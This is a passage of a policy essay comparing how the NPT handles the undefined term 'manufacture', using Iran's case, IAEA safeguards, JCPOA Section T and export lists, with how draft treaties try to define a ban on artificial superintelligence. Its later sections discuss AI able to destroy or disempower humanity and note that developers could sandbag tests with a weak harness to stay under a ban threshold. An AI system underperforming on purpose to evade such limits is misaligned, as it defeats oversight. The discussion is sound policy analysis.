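New facts explain part of the shift. The 2005 finding said that Iran "is pursuing" a weapons effort, and the 2007 intelligence judgment removed the basis for the present tense. But on the question of purpose, the new judgment strengthened the case for a past breach. The 2005 report mainly covered 2002 and 2003, and according to the intelligence agencies, Iran had a weapons programme under government direction for most of that time.

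There is little sign that the department changed its view of the law. It stopped publishing its "warning signs" in 2010, but that does not mean it rejected them. The 2022 sentence is consistent with every reading of Article II, not just the narrow one, even though it places the breach in the future. Nobody doubts that manufacturing a nuclear weapon is a breach, so the sentence does not clarify what "manufacture" means. The department also did not have to decide whether designing a weapon would be enough, because it thought that Iran was not designing one at the time.

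Politics probably explains the word "resolved". Iran's July 2015 nuclear deal with six powers took effect in January 2016, a month after the IAEA's board closed the file. The agency had concluded that coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive did take place, and Iran still denied it. American officials could reasonably have said that Iran had breached Article II before 2004 and was no longer doing so, much as they had treated Libya. But Libya had admitted its programme, and a formal finding against Iran would have reopened a dispute that the deal's supporters wanted to leave behind.

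Politics may have influenced the 2005 finding too. The United States was urging other governments to put pressure on Iran at the time, and a breach of Article II is a much more serious accusation than a safeguards failure. But the evidence of concealment was real, and the IAEA had documented much of it.

### New evidence and the 2025 noncompliance finding

After the file was closed, the IAEA began in 2019 to report uranium particles at places that Iran had never declared. In 2022 the U.S. State Department described four suspect locations. It said that Iran may have had a drilled disc of natural uranium metal at one in 2002 or 2003, and may have carried out explosive tests at another in 2003. The site of the possible tests seems to be Marivan, where the IAEA (2025) considered its information consistent with explosive experiments that used protective shielding, in preparation for using neutron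 detectors.

This evidence matters because the 2015 assessment was weakest on neutrons. Neutron detectors would help scientists test whether a neutron source works when explosives compress it. The detectors also have other uses, and preparing to use one falls short of making a neutron source. But work on conventional munitions is a hard way to explain why explosives and neutron measurement were combined, so the new evidence strengthens the case that the purpose was nuclear.

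Inspectors also reopened a question about uranium metal at an Iranian research laboratory. In 2015 the agency had attributed a possible gap of several kilograms in the records to normal measurement uncertainty. In 2022 inspectors found a discrepancy in material from the same laboratory. The Congressional Research Service reports that in February 2024 Iran submitted corrected accounts, which indicated that it had declared too little uranium in 2003 and 2004, and that it withdrew them that October. Laura Holgate, an American ambassador, asked whether some metal was still missing and what Iran had used it for.

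In November 2024 the IAEA's board asked for a full assessment of Iran's possible undeclared material. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, delivered it on 31 May 2025. He told the board that Iran had repeatedly either failed to answer questions or given answers that were not technically credible, and that it had tried to "sanitize" the locations. In a reply that the IAEA circulated, Iran said it had found further signs that sabotage or a malicious act had caused the contamination. It added that the NPT does not prohibit enriching uranium to 60 per cent, which it was then doing under inspection.

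Iran is right that Article II sets no limit on enrichment, but under the 1968 test the purpose of enrichment can still count against a state. Iran's stated goal was fuel for power reactors, which can run on low-enriched uranium, so a stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent fits that goal poorly. The stock is evidence that Iran wanted at least the option of building a bomb, but weaker evidence that it had decided to build one. American officials continued to say that Iran had not made that decision.

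On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in noncompliance with its safeguards agreement because it had failed to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. Like the 2005 finding, this one did not address Article II. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, and Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*. The board said that Grossi's inability to give assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful raised questions for the Security Council, but it set no date for reporting the matter there. Iran called the resolution politically motivated and announced a new enrichment plant.

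### The attacks and the 2026 review conference

Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 21 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran adopted a law suspending its cooperation with the agency. Grossi and Araghchi agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, after the board passed another resolution.

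France, Germany and the United Kingdom used a procedure in the 2015 deal to restore the Security Council's earlier resolutions, effective 27 September. Iran, China and Russia deny that the three countries had the right to do this. If the restoration is valid, Iran must again suspend enrichment and enrichment research.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped almost all its remaining inspections. By June it could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. American and Iranian officials both said that spring that Iran had not resumed enrichment, according to the Congressional Research Service. On 7 June Iran told the agency that it had already cooperated fully on the old questions and saw no reason for further scrutiny, though inspections could resume after the war. Three days later the board demanded full information and access.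 It made no new finding of noncompliance but said it was ready to take further action.

The war has made the factual questions about Article II harder to answer. Investigators would need documents, witnesses and access to the sites to establish why Iran made its detonators or what it did with its uranium metal. Iran had already altered several of those sites before the attacks, and it now has even less reason to cooperate.

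The NPT's members could have considered the question at their review conference in New York in April and May 2026. Iran addressed the conference on 29 April. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) emphasized the right of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" in its list of priorities for the meeting. The conference ended without a final document, so it produced no agreed judgment on Iran's compliance or reading of Article II.

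On 29 September 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that whether Iran has violated the NPT "is unclear". It said that Iran's safeguards failures appear to violate Article III, but only that Iran "may also have violated" Article II's bans on manufacture and assistance. It noted that experts disagree about whether a breach can be inferred from a state's apparent intentions.

That caution is reasonable for computer modelling, where the law would be uncertain even if Iran confessed. It is less persuasive for the coordinated programme before the end of 2003, where the doubt is mainly about the evidence. If the American intelligence judgment is correct and the detonators were part of that programme, Iran had made bomb components for a forbidden purpose, which would be a breach under the 1968 test.

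## Safeguards and lists that do the work of a definition

The Congressional Research Service could be firmer about whether Iran had violated Article III than about whether it had violated Article II because safeguards deal with nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh and sample. Governments have mostly managed without an agreed meaning of "manufacture" by counting this material. They have also written lists, mainly of equipment that exporters must control and, in Iran's case, of research it must not do.

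### Counting material

The model for comprehensive safeguards agreements dates from the early 1970s. It gives inspectors the objective of timely detection of diversion of nuclear material to the manufacture of nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown", as quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The phrase "for purposes unknown" makes the meaning of "manufacture" much less important. If plutonium is missing and the state cannot explain where it went, the IAEA does not have to show that anybody has begun to make a bomb.

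The board's power to report a state when inspectors cannot rule out diversion serves the same purpose. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that the committee negotiating the model doubted inspectors could ever prove diversion, so it wanted the board to be able to act on a serious suspicion. He thinks the evidence must make diversion more likely than not, so ignorance alone is not enough. But if a state has failed to declare material or activities, he would presume that it may be hiding diversion until the state shows otherwise.

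By Carlson's count, the board had reported six states for non-compliance by 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. It didn't have to interpret Article II to do so. However, he notes that "diversion" and "non-compliance" had no accepted definitions either. South Korea and Egypt both failed to declare nuclear material or activities. The board treated these failures as very serious but didn't find either state in non-compliance. Carlson attributes the failures to problems such as poor training and weak oversight, and he reserves "non-compliance" for fundamental breaches of an agreement. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines the term more broadly, as any violation of a state's obligations under its safeguards agreement, which seems to include both cases. The board therefore still has to judge how serious a failure was, but it does so after inspectors have established what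 the state failed to declare.

The glossary also defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the agency cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal bomb parts.

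| Starting material | Estimated time to finished metal parts |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, already metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months |

These estimates assume that the state has already made, assembled and tested all the non-nuclear parts of its bomb. Under the agency's standard criteria, the estimates determine how quickly inspectors must be able to detect a loss. Because the estimates make the same assumption about every state, inspectors don't need to know whether manufacture has begun.

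The negotiators also set a starting point for safeguards on material, like the one Alva Myrdal had wanted for manufacture. The full safeguards procedures begin after mining and ore processing, when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched.

### Weapons work that uses no nuclear material

A state could design a warhead, build its firing system and test the explosives around a steel core without using any nuclear material. Inspectors' accounts of that material would still balance. Governments disagree about whether the IAEA may investigate such work.

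Those who want to limit the agency's role cite the text of the safeguards agreements, under which states accept inspection for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that nuclear material does not go to weapons. Daniel Joyner, for example, argues that the agency had no business investigating weaponization in Iran. *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (Blanc 2017) reports that Russia has long worried about the agency taking on disarmament work. Governments also have secrets to protect. Iran objected that answering the agency's questions would expose sensitive information about its conventional forces and missiles, and many other countries would be uneasy about nuclear inspectors in their munitions factories.

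The other side, which includes Andreas Persbo, treats research on warheads as a sign that a state may be hiding or misusing nuclear material. Carlson counts signs of weapons-related research among the facts the board should weigh when a state has failed to declare something. The agency's time estimates also support this view. If the other parts of a bomb are ready, a state needs only days to turn highly enriched uranium metal into a weapon, so an agency that waits until material is missing may act too late.

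The IAEA has taken a position between the two. In February 2006 its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the board that "absent some nexus to nuclear material" the agency's legal authority to investigate possible weapons work was limited. The Congressional Research Service adds that the agency may request access to a place without showing such a link, but that member states disagree about how far its right of access extends. The board would be more likely to approve a special inspection if the place were closely connected to nuclear material.

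This compromise seems right as a reading of the agreements, because it lets inspectors follow evidence of weapons work to find material. It doesn't help much if there is no material to find. A state whose physicists had only calculated how a warhead would perform might satisfy every inspection. The additional protocol would add little. It gives inspectors access to some places without nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops, but these places support the production of fissile material.

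### Section T of the Iran deal

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 deal between Iran and six powers, addressed this gap for Iran alone. In Section T of the deal's first annex (UN Security Council, 2016), Iran promised not to engage in four kinds of activity that "could contribute to the development of a nuclear explosive device".

| Activity | Exception | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
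| Designing, developing, acquiring or using computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices | None | Studying another country's bomb |
| Designing, developing, making, acquiring or using systems that detonate explosives at many points and are suitable for a nuclear device | With approval and monitoring, for non-nuclear purposes | Oil exploration, conventional weapons |
| The same for very fast optical and X-ray cameras suitable for developing a nuclear device | With approval and monitoring, for non-nuclear purposes | Research on conventional explosives |
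| The same for neutron sources driven by explosives, and special materials for them | None | Hardly any |

A Joint Commission of Iran, the six powers and the European Union had to approve any exception in advance. It decided by consensus, so any member could block an exception. Other parts of the annex had time limits of 10, 15 or 25 years, but Section T had no expiry date.

Section T's list made it unnecessary to decide whether modelling a bomb counts as manufacture, because Iran had promised not to do it, even to understand an enemy's weapon. Iran also had to get permission before using a dual-use detonation system, and using one without permission was a breach even if the purpose was innocent. Under the 1968 test, other governments need evidence that such a system is for a bomb.

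Section T did not define "nuclear explosive device", and somebody still had to judge whether a detonation system was "suitable" for one. Its list also omitted the studies of fitting a warhead to a missile that had been in the IAEA's file on Iran. But the Security Council separately called on Iran not to work on missiles designed to be capable of carrying nuclear weapons.

The list also did not settle what Article II means. A government that reads "manufacture" narrowly could argue that Iran would not have needed to promise these things if the NPT already forbade them. But governments often restate duties they already have, as Iran did in the same deal when it reaffirmed that it would never seek nuclear weapons. The deal also expressly set no precedent for other states or for rights and obligations under the NPT.

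### How governments argued over verifying the list

Section Q of the annex set out how inspectors could gain access to sites that Iran had not declared. The IAEA first had to explain its concern and ask for clarification. If Iran's answer did not resolve the matter, the agency could request access, and Iran could propose another way of settling it. If Iran and the agency had not agreed within 14 days of that request, the Joint Commission had a week to advise on what Iran must do, and Iran then had three days to comply. Five of the commission's eight members could decide the matter, so the United States, its three European partners and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

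The argument over Section T began in 2017, when American opponents of the deal claimed that the IAEA was not checking compliance with it, or could not. Yukiya Amano, then the agency's head, said in September that "our tools are limited" and that more clarification from the deal's members would help. He also said that Russia had "a different view". Blanc, who defended the deal, replied that the agency had a clear mandate and had reported that it was monitoring Section T. The agency reportedly believed that its powers under the additional protocol covered 90 to 95 per cent of this monitoring, and Blanc thought that Section Q could cover the rest.

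That figure only roughly estimates the agency's powers, not its chance of catching a violation. Inspectors with an unquestioned right to enter a laboratory might still miss a computer model, because a physicist can run one almost anywhere and then delete it.

According to Blanc, the agency's technical managers wanted Iran to declare any earlier work and equipment that Section T now covered, as a baseline. He expected the declaration to be incomplete and misleading. The managers also wanted the deal's members to agree on detailed specifications for suspicious equipment. Blanc feared that precise numbers would "essentially license" equipment and research just below the thresholds, and might stop the agency from acting on other evidence. He preferred to judge each case separately.

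The warning about thresholds is sound, but under Blanc's solution, an Iranian oil company that wanted a detonation system would have had no clear way to tell whether it needed permission. The IAEA could have reduced both problems by using published specifications as guidance while remaining free to investigate equipment that fell below them.

In *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright (2024) surveyed several hundred recent Iranian scientific papers and examined 157 of them closely. They concluded that Iran was "likely violating" the ban on modelling by spreading weapons-related modelling among universities under academic cover. But the ban covers models that simulate nuclear explosive devices, and much of the work they describe only "may be relevant" to designing one. A program that calculates how a shock wave moves through metal could help a bomb designer without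 simulating a bomb. Iran has disguised weapons work before, so the suspicion is reasonable, but here too, deciding whether a general-purpose program breaks the rule requires evidence of what its users wanted it for.

By then the deal had largely collapsed. The United States left in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits on its nuclear activities in July 2019. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the additional protocol and the deal's extra inspection measures, so inspectors could monitor Section T for only about five years. The Congressional Research Service now describes the deal as "effectively no longer in force". The IAEA reported in June 2026 that it had no information about how Iran was carrying out its commitments under the deal.

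### The suppliers' lists

Exporters have used lists for much longer. Article III describes the equipment they must control as "especially designed or prepared", another phrase that the treaty does not define. In 1971 a group of supplier countries began meeting under Claude Zangger of Switzerland to agree on what the phrase covered. They drew up a "trigger list", so called because exporting an item on it triggers a requirement for safeguards on the nuclear material involved. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a separate body whose guidelines the IAEA has published since 1978, keeps a similar list. It also keeps a second list of dual-use items that could make "a major contribution" to a nuclear explosive or to nuclear work outside safeguards.

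The rotor tube that spins inside a gas centrifuge belongs on the trigger list because it is designed for enrichment, while the machine that shapes the tube belongs on the dual-use list because it can also make metal parts for other industries. The trigger list's standard, "especially designed or prepared", is looser than the 1968 test's "single-use component", because it covers a pump built for an enrichment plant even if a chemical factory could use the same pump.

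The suppliers can revise these lists without amending a treaty. The lists also help inspectors. The European Union's *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* requires reports to the IAEA on each export of listed equipment, including the quantity and where the receiving state will use it. The agency can then compare what a supplier says it sold with what the buyer has declared.

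But the lists only govern what suppliers export. A country that makes a listed item for itself does not break an export rule, and a country that obtains one has not necessarily begun to manufacture a bomb. Buyers can also look for equipment just outside the listed specifications. The Iran deal addressed this by requiring approval for sales of any item on the suppliers' lists and anything else the exporting state thought could contribute to forbidden activities.

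### A purpose rule with schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 combines a general rule with lists of chemicals. Under the rule, any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, is a chemical weapon unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. Because the rule doesn't depend on the lists, it covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

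The convention also has three schedules of named chemicals. Schedule 1 contains substances with few peaceful uses, such as sarin and mustard gas, and a state may have no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a choking gas from the First World War that factories now use in large amounts to make plastics. Schedule 2 lies between them. The schedules determine what states must declare and what inspectors visit, but a chemical can be a weapon without being on any schedule.

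The general rule covers chemicals that the schedules leave out. Chlorine is on no schedule because it is too common in water treatment and industry, but using it as a weapon still breaks the convention. International investigators concluded that Syrian forces dropped it on the town of Douma in 2018. The Novichok nerve agents, one of which attackers used in the English city of Salisbury that same year, were not on the schedules until the parties added them in 2019, but the general rule had already made them illegal as weapons.

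The NPT regime has similar lists but no equally broad purpose rule. The chemical convention also has a permanent organization to carry out inspections, and any party can demand a surprise "challenge" inspection of another, though none did in the convention's first 25 years. Governments evidently find it hard to accuse one another of having a banned purpose, even when a treaty gives them a procedure for doing so.

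### When a treaty can manage with vague words

The chemical weapons negotiators needed both a purpose rule and schedules because there are many ways to make a poison, often from common ingredients. Fissile material, by contrast, is scarce and can be measured, and a state can't build a bomb without it, even after finishing every calculation. This is the main reason the NPT's members could leave "manufacture" undefined.

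Counting works only if inspectors have a reliable starting inventory and continued access. Because Iran reduced its cooperation after February 2021, the IAEA lost its "continuity of knowledge" about centrifuges and their parts, which the agency says it cannot restore. The Arms Control Association's *Constraining Iran's Nuclear Potential in the Absence of the JCPOA* warned in 2024 that such gaps could make the limits in a future agreement hard to verify, even if Iran cooperated.

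Other governments also need enough time to respond once inspectors discover that material is missing. Analysts often measure that time by "breakout time", the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran's breakout time was two to three months before the 2015 deal, about 12 months under it and about a week by early 2024. On 14 April that year, the day after it attacked Israel with missiles, Iran closed its nuclear facilities to inspectors. The association said that a delay of even a few days could give Iran a head start.

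With 12 months' warning, governments could respond to missing uranium while their lawyers still disagreed about whether manufacture had begun. If they had only a week, they would need to know beforehand how much of the other work needed for a weapon the state had already done. They cannot learn this from material accounting, and Article II does not clearly forbid all of that work.

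## How draft AI treaties define what is forbidden

Anyone drafting a treaty against artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to describe something nobody has built. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with notes on each article and a preamble modelled on the NPT's. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop ASI from being developed until people know how to make it safe. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and they call their numerical limits guesses.

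### What the parties would promise

Article I of the draft forbids a party to "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" ASI "by any means", so the ban applies whatever method is used. Companies now build AI by deep learning, a kind of machine learning in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside a program until its answers improve. Scher and colleagues feared that a ban on machine learning alone would encourage researchers to look for methods it did not cover.

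"Develop" covers earlier work than the NPT's "manufacture" does, and a state can "seek to develop" something without getting anywhere. Seeking implies a purpose, but the ban on developing ASI has no such condition, so a state that created it by accident would also be in breach. The drafters intended this. Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce ASI, Article I also forbids activities that "materially advance" toward it. (Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, leaves open which research a treaty should prohibit.)

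The promise omits two of the NPT's verbs, "receive" and "otherwise acquire". A government that stole a finished system and stored it without switching it on would not obviously have developed or deployed it. The omission is probably an oversight, and copying the NPT's wording would correct it.

### The definition of ASI

Article II defines ASI as any AI with "sufficiently superhuman cognitive performance" to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The definition depends on the system's capability, regardless of its owner's purpose. A system used by a hospital to find new medicines would count if it had this ability, and so would one trained never to harm anyone. The definition therefore avoids the weakness that the Latin American drafters found in a test based on intention.

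The word "AI" sets the outer limit, as "device" did in the Treaty of Tlatelolco. The draft applies it to any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, or that acts in the physical, social or digital world. Scher and colleagues adapted this wording from an American whistleblower bill and think it may be too broad, since it should not cover spellcheckers. The breadth does little harm here, because a spellchecker could not destroy humanity. The word "performs" is a bigger problem, because it raises the same question as an unassembled bomb. A trained AI is a large file of numbers that performs no tasks until someone loads it onto computer chips. Article II does not settle whether a state that keeps the file in one building and the chips in another has an ASI.

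The only measure of "sufficiently superhuman" is the outcome. The phrase excludes a simple program wired to launch nuclear missiles, which might destroy humanity without being intelligent. But Article II does not require the system to be superhuman at everything, while the introduction to the same document describes ASI as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". A system that was brilliant at designing viruses and deceiving people but poor at law might meet the definition in Article II but not the one in the introduction.

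Inspectors would find it hardest to judge whether a system could "successfully execute" the destruction of humanity. Success would depend partly on the outside world, such as how well computer networks resist attack and how carefully laboratories check orders for dangerous genes. The same program might therefore count as ASI one year but not the next, after defences improved. Inspectors could not safely test this ability, because a successful test would destroy humanity. They could ask the system for a plan and have experts assess it, but the system might be much more intelligent than the experts.

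The threshold is also very high, so an AI that could kill a billion people, but not everyone, would fall outside the definition. It is less clear whether "destruction" includes permanently taking power away from humanity, which Scher and colleagues also want to prevent.

### Limits that an inspector could apply

The draft relies mainly on limiting training, the process that gives an AI its abilities. It sets these limits as a number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps performed during training.

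| Training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New system, above 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of a system that predates the treaty, above 10²³ | Forbidden |
| Other training above 10²² | Allowed only with approval from American and Chinese inspectors, using approved methods |
| Up to 10²² | Free |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform 10²² operations. The limit of 10²⁴ operations is below the number used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the best available in August 2025. The draft allows exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

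An inspector can apply these rules before a system exists, because a developer must submit its code, data and an estimate of the training operations before training starts. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what an AI can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict this before training. They argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over vague wording, and cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

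Article II connects the training limits to the definition by requiring others to assume that AI development aims to create ASI if it breaks those limits without authorization from the treaty's technical body. The 1968 test for "manufacture" worked in the other direction, using evidence of a state's purpose to help show a breach. Under Article II, a company that trained an oversized weather model without permission would count as seeking ASI, and the article does not mention any right to prove otherwise. This makes enforcement much easier, but a finding that somebody was "seeking ASI" might be very weak evidence of what they were trying to do.

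The limits serve the same purpose as counting fissile material under the NPT, but they are a less stable substitute for a definition. The amount of plutonium in a bomb does not shrink much from year to year, whereas the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI ability has fallen about threefold each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. If that continued, in a little over four years 10²² operations would be enough to train a model that now takes 10²⁴. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods. It lets the head of the technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it.

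### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, has gathered more than 71,000 signatures. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. The call does not define superintelligence, but an introductory paragraph describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

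This is also a test of capability, but it is easier to apply than Article II of the draft treaty because it compares the system with people. Once a system existed, examiners could choose a set of tasks, recruit the best people at each and compare the results. They would still have to decide what "significantly" and "essentially all" mean. They would also have to decide whether "all humans" means every individual or humanity working together, since a system might be better than any single chemist and still worse than the chemical industry. The description would also leave out a system that was dangerous in only a few fields, such as the virus designer.

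News reports described the threshold differently. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) referred to AI "vastly more capable than humans", while The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) described systems "more intelligent than humans", a much lower bar. The difference matters little for a petition, whose signatories only had to agree that development should stop before superintelligence, but a government that signed a treaty would need to know which of its laboratories had to close.

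### What American officials now call "super intelligence"

In September 2026 the United States gave the term a far wider official meaning. President Trump's executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter's analysis, *What’s In A Name?* (2026), explains that for now the new term means the same as "artificial intelligence" in existing law. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* gives the legal definition, which covers machine-based systems that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people have set, and so seems to include spam filters. An inspector could apply this definition easily, but a treaty that used it would ban nearly all AI.

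People in the AI industry usually reserve the word for systems "smarter and more capable than humans across every imaginable skillset", according to The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*. The article also quotes the ethicist Simon Coghlan, who objects that the official term exaggerates what present systems can do.

On the day of the order, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies also signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord does not seem to define "super intelligence". IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the document at length, and Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* lists its commitments, but neither reports a definition. The commitments do not need one because they apply to frontier models instead. According to Arnold & Porter, the accord calls for controls and audits at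 every company "training and deploying frontier models", meaning the most advanced ones. "Frontier" is also vague, but a company that has signed voluntarily can decide for itself where the frontier begins.

A legal definition may follow, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose one and to assess whether it should modify or replace the existing definition of AI. That period ended on 28 November, and no proposal seems to be public yet. The order does not specify whether the proposal will be published, and only Congress could put it into law. On the same day Trump wrote that the head of the US financial regulator, the SEC, would "soon be making that term mandatory", according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*, but he did not explain who would have to use it.

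The United States and China have used different names for the same talks. On 25 September the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The United States said both sides had agreed to the term. The next day, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Under the executive order signed a few days later, the two names mean the same thing, so the difference need not affect the talks.

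If a treaty banned "super intelligence" without defining it, an American lawyer could cite the order's definition, and a Chinese lawyer could reply that Beijing had never adopted it. Under the Vienna Convention, a word has a special meaning only if the parties intended it, so an interpreter would probably reject the order's definition and look for the ordinary meaning. The industry's usage and the Statement's description would then be better guides, but they differ over how far a system must surpass people and at how many tasks. The United States and China would run the draft agreement at first, each with a veto, so they would need to agree on a definition before signing.

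| Text | How it identifies its object | Could an inspector apply it before the system exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement, definition of ASI | By capability: whether it could destroy humanity | No |
| Draft agreement, training limits | By how developers build it | Yes |
| Statement on Superintelligence | By capability, compared with people | No, but tests might work afterwards |
| Executive order of September 2026 | By the kind of task it performs | Yes, but it covers nearly all AI |
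| White House Accord | As "frontier models" | Not without a further definition |

### One model with two scores

Drafters could try to make a capability threshold precise by using a test score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for Astra, OpenAI's most advanced public model. The scores depended on the "harness", the software that connects the model to the puzzles and manages the information it works with. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used features OpenAI designed to manage that information.

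If a treaty banned every system that scored above 90 per cent, Astra would be lawful when tested with one harness and unlawful with the other. The treaty would therefore have to specify the harness, the number of attempts, the computing budget and who runs the test. The White House Accord specifies no single testing method, and the companies will meet to develop standards, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

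The foundation treats the lower score as the fair way to compare models from different companies. For a ban, the higher score is the better guide, because anyone misusing the system would give it the best software available. The same reasoning applies to very small nuclear test explosions. But even the higher score is only a minimum, since somebody may later write a better harness. Companies now advertise their best results, but a ban would give them a reason to seek low scores, and they might submit a model with a clumsy harness to stay below the threshold.

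A perfect score on this test also could not show that a system was superintelligent. People can solve every puzzle, so a system that solves them all has only matched people at these puzzles. To apply the Statement's description, examiners would need tasks on which it is possible to do much better than the best people.

The two scores also show a gap in the draft's training limits. Adding a new harness does not change the numbers inside a trained model, so it does not count as training under the limits. A company could therefore make a finished system considerably more capable without reporting anything under those rules. Scher and colleagues recognize that controlling how people use finished systems would require more intrusive measures, which is one reason they want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous one.

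### Banning something that nobody has built

In 1968, governments argued about whether borderline cases, such as charges for digging canals, were nuclear explosive devices, but everybody agreed that a warhead was one. Superintelligence does not exist, so drafters of AI treaties cannot start from an agreed example and argue only about borderline cases.

Scher and colleagues reply that a treaty can ban a dangerous technology before it exists, and cite the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons as a precedent. The protocol forbids states to use laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye with corrective lenses. It also forbids transferring such weapons to anyone.

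The protocol shows that governments can ban a weapon before it becomes common. But it is a weak precedent for a ban on development, because it covers only use and transfer. Scher and colleagues note that it does not try to stop everyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident. The weapon was also much easier to describe, because people already knew how lasers worked and what they could do to an eye, and a technician can measure a beam without injuring anyone.

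The protocol's phrase "specifically designed" would also fail in a ban on superintelligence. It makes the designer's purpose part of the definition, which probably exempts a laser rangefinder that accidentally damages someone's sight. No AI company designs its products to destroy humanity, so a similar clause in an AI treaty would exempt practically every developer. The drafters fear that training will produce an AI able to destroy humanity without anybody planning it.

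The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for banning something unknown, because its general rule does not depend on a list of known poisons. However, chemists can test a small sample of a new poison in a sealed laboratory. If superintelligence is as dangerous as the drafters believe, even the first working system could cause a catastrophe.

For systems built by today's methods, this is a good reason to rely on training limits and to use the definition mainly to state the treaty's aim. But the words "by any means" also cover methods nobody has invented yet, some of which might need fewer than 10²² operations. Inspectors would then have no number to check and would have to judge from the definition alone whether a system could destroy humanity.

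## Which AI research would count as prohibited preparation

Inspectors would seldom have to make that judgment if an agreement had already stopped the research leading to such a system. Article I of the November 2025 draft agreement is meant to do this by barring parties from engaging in or permitting activities that "materially advance" toward ASI. Article II counts "precursor steps" as dangerous AI activities. Scher and colleagues want the ban to be this broad because nobody knows where the point of no return lies.

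The Soviet draft of 1965 contained a similar ban on preparation, but the NPT's drafters dropped it. The AI draft bans preparation and also tries to explain what the term means, because its Article I forbids these activities only "as described in this Agreement" and leaves the details to later articles.

The phrase "materially advance" is hard to apply without details. When Alva Myrdal compared the manufacture of a bomb to a ladder, people already knew what a finished bomb was, and an engineer could estimate how far each step was from one. If nobody knows how much more progress would produce ASI, nobody can reliably tell whether one experiment brings it materially closer. That uncertainty is the drafters' reason for banning preparation, but it is also a reason to doubt that anyone could apply the ban without a list of what it covers.

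### What the draft restricts and what it leaves free

Article VIII supplies the list. It restricts only research that would materially advance toward ASI or make the agreement harder to verify, and it names four kinds:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing power it needs
- decentralized training methods that would let somebody develop ASI outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the training limits
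- advances in manufacturing AI-relevant chips or their parts
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips

The *Summary* (2026) from MIRI, the drafters' own institute, calls limits on large training runs "a solid start" but warns that better algorithms and hardware make a dangerous AI easier to train over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another advance of that size could make the agreement's training limits far too generous with little warning.

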